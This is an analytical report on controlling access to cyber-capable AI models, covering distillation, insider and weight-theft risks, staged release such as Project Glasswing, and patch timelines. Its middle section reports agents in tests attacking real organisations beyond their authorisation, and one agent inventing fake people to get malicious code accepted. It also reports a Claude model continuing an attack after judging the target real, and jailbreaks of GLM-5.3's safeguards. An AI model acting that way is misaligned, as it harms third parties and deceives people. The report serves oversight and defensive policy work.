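It is uncertain how much a copier gains from distillation. Anthropic said in its letter that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview sooner. But the alleged Alibaba campaign ended four days before Anthropic released Fable 5, the first Mythos-level model open to the public. The answers it collected therefore presumably came mostly from weaker Claude models, unless the accounts also had access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic isn't reported to have alleged. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* points out that nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of Kimi K3's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from the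 company's own work.

The law also offers limited protection against copying. According to Osmonbekov (2026), existing US export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in one of OpenAI's processes that let researchers transfer records of a model's reasoning between models, which could have made a rival cheaper to train.

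### Insiders and third-party platforms

If an employee of an approved security company uses a permissive model to attack someone, the attack looks to the model's developer like an approved customer's security work. The employer can more easily notice the misuse because it knows which clients the employee is assigned to. But it can detect the misuse this way only if it receives the employee's activity records and checks them against its contracts.

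AI companies face the same problem with their own staff. Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that someone might take a job there under a false identity, or that outsiders might pressure employees to share sensitive data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recorder in an executive meeting room. The accusation is unproven and concerns company secrets, not misuse of a model, but someone with that kind of access could also learn where a restricted model runs and who can reach it.

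Access controls can also fail when customers reach a model through another company's platform. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports a warning in the same filing that customer verification varies by access channel and that safeguards may be disabled inadvertently. Suppose a security company builds a scanning service on a permissive model and sells it online, and a criminal signs up and enters a hospital's address. The developer has verified the security company, but the security company must check whether its new client is authorized to scan the hospital.

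### Theft of the weights

Someone who steals a hosted model's weights can use it as freely as an open-weight model, if they have enough computing power to run it. In the two most prominent break-ins at leading AI companies by outside security researchers in 2026, the researchers apparently did not reach the weights, but they got worryingly close to other sensitive material.

In October a security startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. It used AI agents to find flaws in business software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and staff messages about advanced models. Anthropic said Cathedral entered only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and did not reach the company's code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. The test took place under a programme that lets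 outside researchers look for vulnerabilities, according to UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours*. Anthropic says Cathedral first spent several days trying to get in through Anthropic's own software, and the 12-hour figure apparently excludes that time.

Cathedral sells AI-based security services, so an alarming report helps it win customers, and Anthropic has an incentive to play down the damage. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed the findings for the Washington Post, thought Cathedral had found "something big" and that Anthropic could have done much better.

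In July, three researchers from Hacktron AI took less than 72 hours to get from OpenAI's public developer forum into its internal code repository. Infobae says they spent under $3,000 on AI use and received a $6,500 reward.

Infobae concludes that the AI companies protect their models closely but run the rest of the business on the same office software as other companies. This conclusion is plausible for Cathedral's test but less so for Hacktron's, since a code repository is much closer to the model than a payroll system is. It also does not show that the models' protections would withstand a state, which could take months and would not follow the rules of a reward programme. Office systems also matter to the model's security. The Mythos Preview group reportedly found the model using information from a breach at another company, and staff messages about unreleased models could give an intruder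 similar clues.

### When the environment is the last safeguard

A model with fewer guardrails is more likely to carry out a dangerous action, whether or not the user intended it. When trusted users get such a model, safety depends much more on where they run it, including which networks it can reach and whether anyone is monitoring it.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models, with open internet access and the developers' classifiers switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The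 maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI's staff were authorised to use the models, and nobody told the agents to attack outsiders or deceive anyone. The agents did these things while trying to complete the challenge, so better identity checks would not have stopped them.

AISI also says its own choices contributed. It had left internet access open so agents could download tools, and had not specifically told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the challenge seem impossible to solve legitimately, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. AISI isn't yet sure when the main agent understood that its actions were real.

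Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) included such an action, compared with one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs. These rates are a poor basis for predicting how often the models would do this elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, and most of the actions came from one connected line of activity.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI discovered it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic. The team then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no system designed to monitor the test in real time, though one might have prevented most of the three-day delay.

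Anthropic had found similar incidents a few days earlier. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error involving Irregular, an outside testing partner, had left a connection open. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It eventually concluded that the system was probably real but continued, while another model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

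In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case after scanning about 481 million transcripts. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same partner had built all four test environments. A partner's mistake can therefore recur wherever a developer uses its systems.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure to align the models. By the end of August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them, along with AISI's incident, to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The later explanation fits the evidence better, because an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued once it suspected the company was real.

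The partner-side risks also apply to customers. A small penetration testing firm with a permissive model may have less monitoring than AISI and more connections to real systems. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic migliora la sicurezza dell'ambiente di test*, Anthropic recommends that partners testing without cyber safeguards use isolated environments, checks for configuration errors, tasks that can be solved as intended, explicit lists of targets and permitted actions, and live monitoring. A customer's work often requires a connection to a client's network, so complete isolation won't always be possible, but the other measures would still help.

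### What good control would include

Each person should have their own credential, valid only for the models they need. If a whole team shares a login, the developer can't tell which member misused it or cut off one person without cutting off everyone. Credentials that expire quickly limit how long a thief can use them. If a key lasts 24 hours and a thief takes it at a random moment, it will work for another 12 hours on average. Quick expiry wouldn't stop an insider who can request a new key.

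Logs should record who used which model, for what task and against which system. The developer or partner can then look for use that doesn't match a person's permissions, even when the requests are harmless, such as building a website. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an Anthropic system for customers that won't let the developer keep full records. It combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

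Limits on tasks and targets work best when enforced outside the model. If a contract covers 12 servers, the network can block connections to everything else, whether the model has misunderstood its instructions or the user has gone beyond the contract. AISI is now adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges. A tester may discover halfway through that a 13th server belongs in the test, so someone has to be able to approve additions quickly. The limits fail if the customer lied about controlling the original 12. A developer or partner can make that harder by asking for proof of control, such as a unique code that the customer places on each server before the test begins.

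A developer must be able to revoke access within minutes, for one person, one partner or one model. The Mythos Preview group reportedly kept its access for at least two weeks, and in June Anthropic had to shut out every user of two models because it couldn't separate out the users covered by the government's order. A developer that revokes access quickly will sometimes cut off the wrong customer, as OpenAI did when it removed Blue access by mistake. That could be very harmful to a hospital in the middle of an intrusion, so someone with the authority to restore access should be available just as quickly.

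## Staged release and how long a head start lasts

An access control only has to hold until attackers can get an equivalent model somewhere else. Staged release tries to use that time to make software safer. The developer first gives a new model to a few trusted users, who look for flaws in important software and repair them. Meanwhile, the developer tests its safeguards and gives more people access once it thinks the safeguards are good enough. The plan works to the extent that repairs reach people's computers before attackers get an equivalent model.

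### GPT-2 in 2019

The best-known early case of staged release was GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It published a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

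That outcome may mean that the delay gave people time to prepare, or that the model was never very dangerous. GPT-2 showed that a company can release a model in steps and study each one. Two recent graduates published their own full-sized version in August, before OpenAI did, which showed how quickly others can catch up. But GPT-2 couldn't test the main argument for staging the release of a cyber-capable model, which is that a delay gives people time to repair flaws, because there were no flaws for anyone to repair while GPT-2 was held back.

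### Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic began a staged release of Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first members included Apple, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search their own code and open-source programs for flaws, test compiled software, and run penetration tests. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model before relying on them for a model like Mythos.

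By 22 May, the members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. In October, CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reported at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities for April to July, plus 5,500 from Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software. More than 33,000 of these were serious.

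Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports just over 9,300 patches, which is about 7% of the total number of flaws if each patch fixed one. The same article says that only 33 organisations supplied data, and that Anthropic thinks the true number of flaws is at least five times higher. Glasswing had about 200 members by then, so Anthropic seems to assume that members who supplied no data found nearly as many flaws as those who did, though they may well have found fewer.

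### Repairs to open-source software

The open-source figures are easier to follow because Anthropic publishes them on a dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the counts of reports and patches for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives them for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
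| Patches Anthropic knows of | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog nearly tripled. Maintainers issued 532 patches in the 164 days between the two counts. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more reports.

The backlog is probably smaller than it looks. Maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and 3,225 of the reports were sent without an outside firm checking them first, so some describe flaws that don't exist. Even so, people are the bottleneck, because outside security firms have to confirm what the model finds before maintainers can write and release a fix. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

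Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for them. Opus 4.7 is weaker than Mythos Preview and was already on general sale, so those repairs didn't depend on access to a restricted model.

Glasswing's harshest critic is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, including just 15 since September. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, repeated the figure of 217, which comes from Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. The ledger lags well behind Anthropic's dashboard. Garrity's September article gave the dashboard total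 as 421, and by that count maintainers had patched 208 more flaws by November, rather than 15. The reason for the mismatch is unclear, and Anthropic could settle the matter by reconciling its two sets of numbers.

Other criticisms are stronger. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The headline totals of serious flaws may therefore be inflated wherever they rely on Claude's own rating. Security expert Bruce Schneier also complains, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* on Schneier on Security, that Anthropic has asked people to trust results it won't publish in detail. Anthropic says details would endanger users until patches are widely installed. That is a fair reason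 to withhold a description of an open flaw, but not a count of how many flaws each partner has closed.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI staged the release of GPT-6 Astra by limiting what the public version would do, instead of withholding the whole model. OpenAI (2026) describes Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September and would reach paying customers within days. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews code and writes patches but refuses to write an exploit to demonstrate a flaw.

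OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Fortune (2026) adds that OpenAI sees defensive security sales as a critical source of revenue, so it has both a commercial and a defensive reason to widen access.

OpenAI said access through Daybreak Blue would follow. Nearly three months after launch, the only Blue users with access were those whose organisations were also approved for Red. The delay may be prudent given how well Astra attacks hardened networks, but it shortens the defenders' head start.

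Attackers had no public version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak. But every Astra customer uses a model that has the withheld skills, so testers keep their advantage only until attackers get past the guardrails.

### Government testing before release

On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and security. Anthropic, which worked with officials on the approach behind it, has since promised designated agencies early access to any model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security. The agencies could test both the model and its safeguards before a broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The order also sets up a government clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic has promised to join.

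CAISI and AISI tested several versions of the classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and Anthropic says that government testers found a range of vulnerabilities. They found some of these only after release, so a classifier that passes testing beforehand may still have vulnerabilities.

Early testing might have made the June suspension less disruptive. The government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 ten days after the executive order and three days after the model's release. Before any customer relied on the model, officials and the company could have agreed on what kind of bypass would be unacceptable. Amazon's researchers might still have found their technique later, but both sides would have had a standard to judge it by.

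Anthropic wants a voluntary testing standard for the industry, but it also calls for regulation that would bind every leading developer. Both the standard and the regulation would have little force abroad. CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot AI published its weights, but they could not have made the company delay publication.

### How long the head start lasted

Mythos Preview is the best-measured case so far. Times in the table are counted from the model's announcement on 7 April, although many launch partners had already been using it for several weeks.

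| What became available | Days after 7 April | What an attacker could get |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, through a contractor's access | 0 | The model itself, for a handful of people |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | Similar scores in UK tests, behind guardrails |
| Fable 5 | 63 | A Mythos-level model, behind much stricter filters |
| GLM-5.3, open-weight | 116 to 146 | Similar results on one exploit test, with guardrails that users can remove |

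Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in the part of Google Chrome that runs web programs. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

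Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and benefits if governments worry about open-weight rivals. But they report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the open-weight model most capable at cyber tasks. ExploitBench covers only one piece of software, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 can match Mythos Preview in a full attack on a company network.

The length of the head start depends on the attacker. A team skilled enough to jailbreak GPT-5.5 waited about two weeks, plus however long the jailbreak took. A criminal who needed a model without working guardrails waited four to five months. That wait is close to AISI's estimate of four to seven months on cyber tasks, and to an estimate of about four months overall from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. AISI's estimate held even for Mythos Preview's jump in capability, at least on exploit development.

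Anthropic expected its head start to last longer than it did. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, published on 2 June 2026, it predicted that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI already had one with similar scores, and Z.ai followed less than three months later.

Anthropic's stated condition for wider release was strong safeguards rather than finished repairs, and it published no measure of how strong the safeguards had to be. On 2 June it wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else had safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. It released Fable 5 a week later, when maintainers had probably patched only a small part of the vulnerabilities it had reported.

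### Time to repair and install

A flaw is closed in time on a particular computer if

f + r + i < H

where f is the number of days until someone finds and reports the flaw, r the days until a patch exists, i the days until the owner installs it, and H the length of the head start. Suppose defenders find a flaw on day 30, the maintainer needs 14 days, and a hospital takes another 45 to install the patch. The hospital is safe on day 89. That is early enough against someone who has to wait for GLM-5.3 but too late against someone who can jailbreak GPT-5.5. If the maintainer needs 90 days instead of 14, the hospital is late in both cases.

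The published figures for r vary a lot. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 reported to them. The average leaves out the flaws that were still unpatched, so the typical wait is probably much longer.

The industry's usual disclosure deadlines are also suited to slower work. By convention, the finder of a flaw publishes it after 90 days or, if it is patched within that time, about 45 days after the patch. A flaw patched just before the deadline could therefore stay unpublished for about 135 days, roughly as long as Z.ai took to produce GLM-5.3.

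Anthropic and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, have both decided that this is too long. The table combines the deadlines from Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

| Who reports the flaw | Deadline in late 2026 | Later deadline |
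|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, serious flaws | 90 days | 30 days from January 2027 |
| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from January 2027 |
| Google's Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from February 2027, 30 days from January 2028 |

Anthropic's reason is rediscovery, in which a second person or model finds the same flaw, and it says this happens more often as models improve. Anthropic gives no rate, but if the chance of rediscovery were, hypothetically, 5% a month, an unpatched flaw would have a 14% chance of becoming known to someone else within three months. At 30% a month, the chance would be 66%, and secrecy would mostly protect attackers who already know about the flaw. VulnCheck reports that the number of findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November. This is some evidence that rediscovery is becoming more common, though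 part of the increase may come from record-keeping, because Anthropic updates the ledger in large batches.

Anthropic's new 30-day disclosure deadline gives volunteer maintainers less time to fix serious bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026) reports that some maintainers have already missed the old 90-day deadline. Anthropic is giving them another 30 days before it discloses their bugs. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to eventually "burn out and give up". Anthropic tries to include a patch with each report and says it will agree on a sustainable pace before sending one project many reports. If it keeps to that, the deadline should do less harm.

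Patch installation is the least measured step and may be the most dangerous. Attackers can study a patch to work out which flaw it repairs, and exploiting a known flaw is easier than finding a new one. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, public information about two known flaws. It combined the flaws into a working exploit in eight hours for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention. The head start therefore helps defenders mainly until the patch comes out. After that, an attacker can use a cheaper model, and a hospital that waits 45 days to install the patch is exposed for most of that time.

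### Whether restriction is pointless

Uren argued in June that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for everyone being able to run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their own computer, and to focus on securing systems instead of on guardrails and export bans. Schneier takes a similar view in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, published on Schneier on Security. He thinks having AI companies report malicious users could gain "a few months at best", because people running open models on their own machines won't be reported.

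GLM-5.3 supported their forecast within about two months. But AISI measured open models as months behind the leading ones, and nobody has reported an open-weight model that can take over the same hardened network as GPT-6 Astra. Schneier therefore goes too far when he writes that small open models, especially several working together, are already as good as the leading ones.

Even a temporary restriction can be worthwhile because it gives maintainers time to repair flaws. Once a maintainer has fixed a flaw and users have updated, no later model can exploit it, however widely that model spreads. The recent pace of open-source repairs is about 100 patches a month, so a four-month delay would allow roughly 400, in addition to whatever Glasswing's members repaired in their own products. That is a real benefit, but small compared with a backlog of more than 4,000.

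Developers can also renew the advantage. Anthropic had replaced Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 by the time GLM-5.3 caught up with the older model. If each new model finds flaws that its predecessors missed, and defenders get each model a few months early, attackers will always be working with an older tool. But this only helps defenders who can repair flaws faster than new models reveal them, and the open-source figures so far show that repairs are slower.

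There is little sign yet of the harm that restriction was supposed to delay. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's point that by 6 October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only 2 of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic. Neither fact is strong evidence about whether the delay was worthwhile. Attackers rarely announce which model they used, and a low rate of exploitation would be expected both if the flaws were unimportant and if defenders had fixed the important ones first. As with GPT-2, the absence of disaster doesn't show whether the precaution worked or was unnecessary.

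Uren's advice is still sound, and it is compatible with restricting access. Anthropic tells network owners to secure their default settings, require more than a password to sign in, and keep full logs, because these measures help even when a patch is late. Restricting the newest models for a few months gives them time to do this. Planning on having longer would be a mistake, as would imposing heavy limits on a hosted model after an equivalent is free to download.

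### Who is left out of the first stage

Anthropic chose members whose software many other people depend on. It estimated that, for most of the roughly 150 organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. But it acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented in the first group. About 200 members had the most advanced tools, and Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need them.

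Defenders outside the first group get the patches but not the model that found the flaws. As HaystackID put it, defenders outside Glasswing "inherit the threat model without the tool". The patches also create extra work. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many as usual. A town council with one technician has to test and install them all while attackers study the same patches.

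Access widened in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program and created three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that smaller security firms, open-source maintainers and researchers with a record of reporting flaws may now qualify for the first tier, Defense Access. The second, Red Team Access, is for organisations that carry out authorized attacks, and individuals can't apply. The third goes to a few organisations that test systems such as power grids, and Anthropic vets each one with the US government.

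Anthropic tested what the first two tiers unlock by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage attack challenges, five times each:

| Access | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50 | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The results suggest that the filters treat the tiers very differently, as Anthropic intended. Like OpenAI's test of Blue, they provide little evidence about everyday defensive work.

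The October expansion came too late to give many small defenders a head start. They had been able to use weaker Claude models with fewer restrictions since the spring, and Fable 5 with its wide filters since the summer. But the programme did not offer them a Mythos-class model with reduced safeguards until 6 October, 182 days after Glasswing began and at least five weeks after anyone could download GLM-5.3. A future programme could reserve some early places for hospitals, small security firms and volunteer maintainers, or pay contractors to install patches and check logs for defenders that can't run the model themselves.
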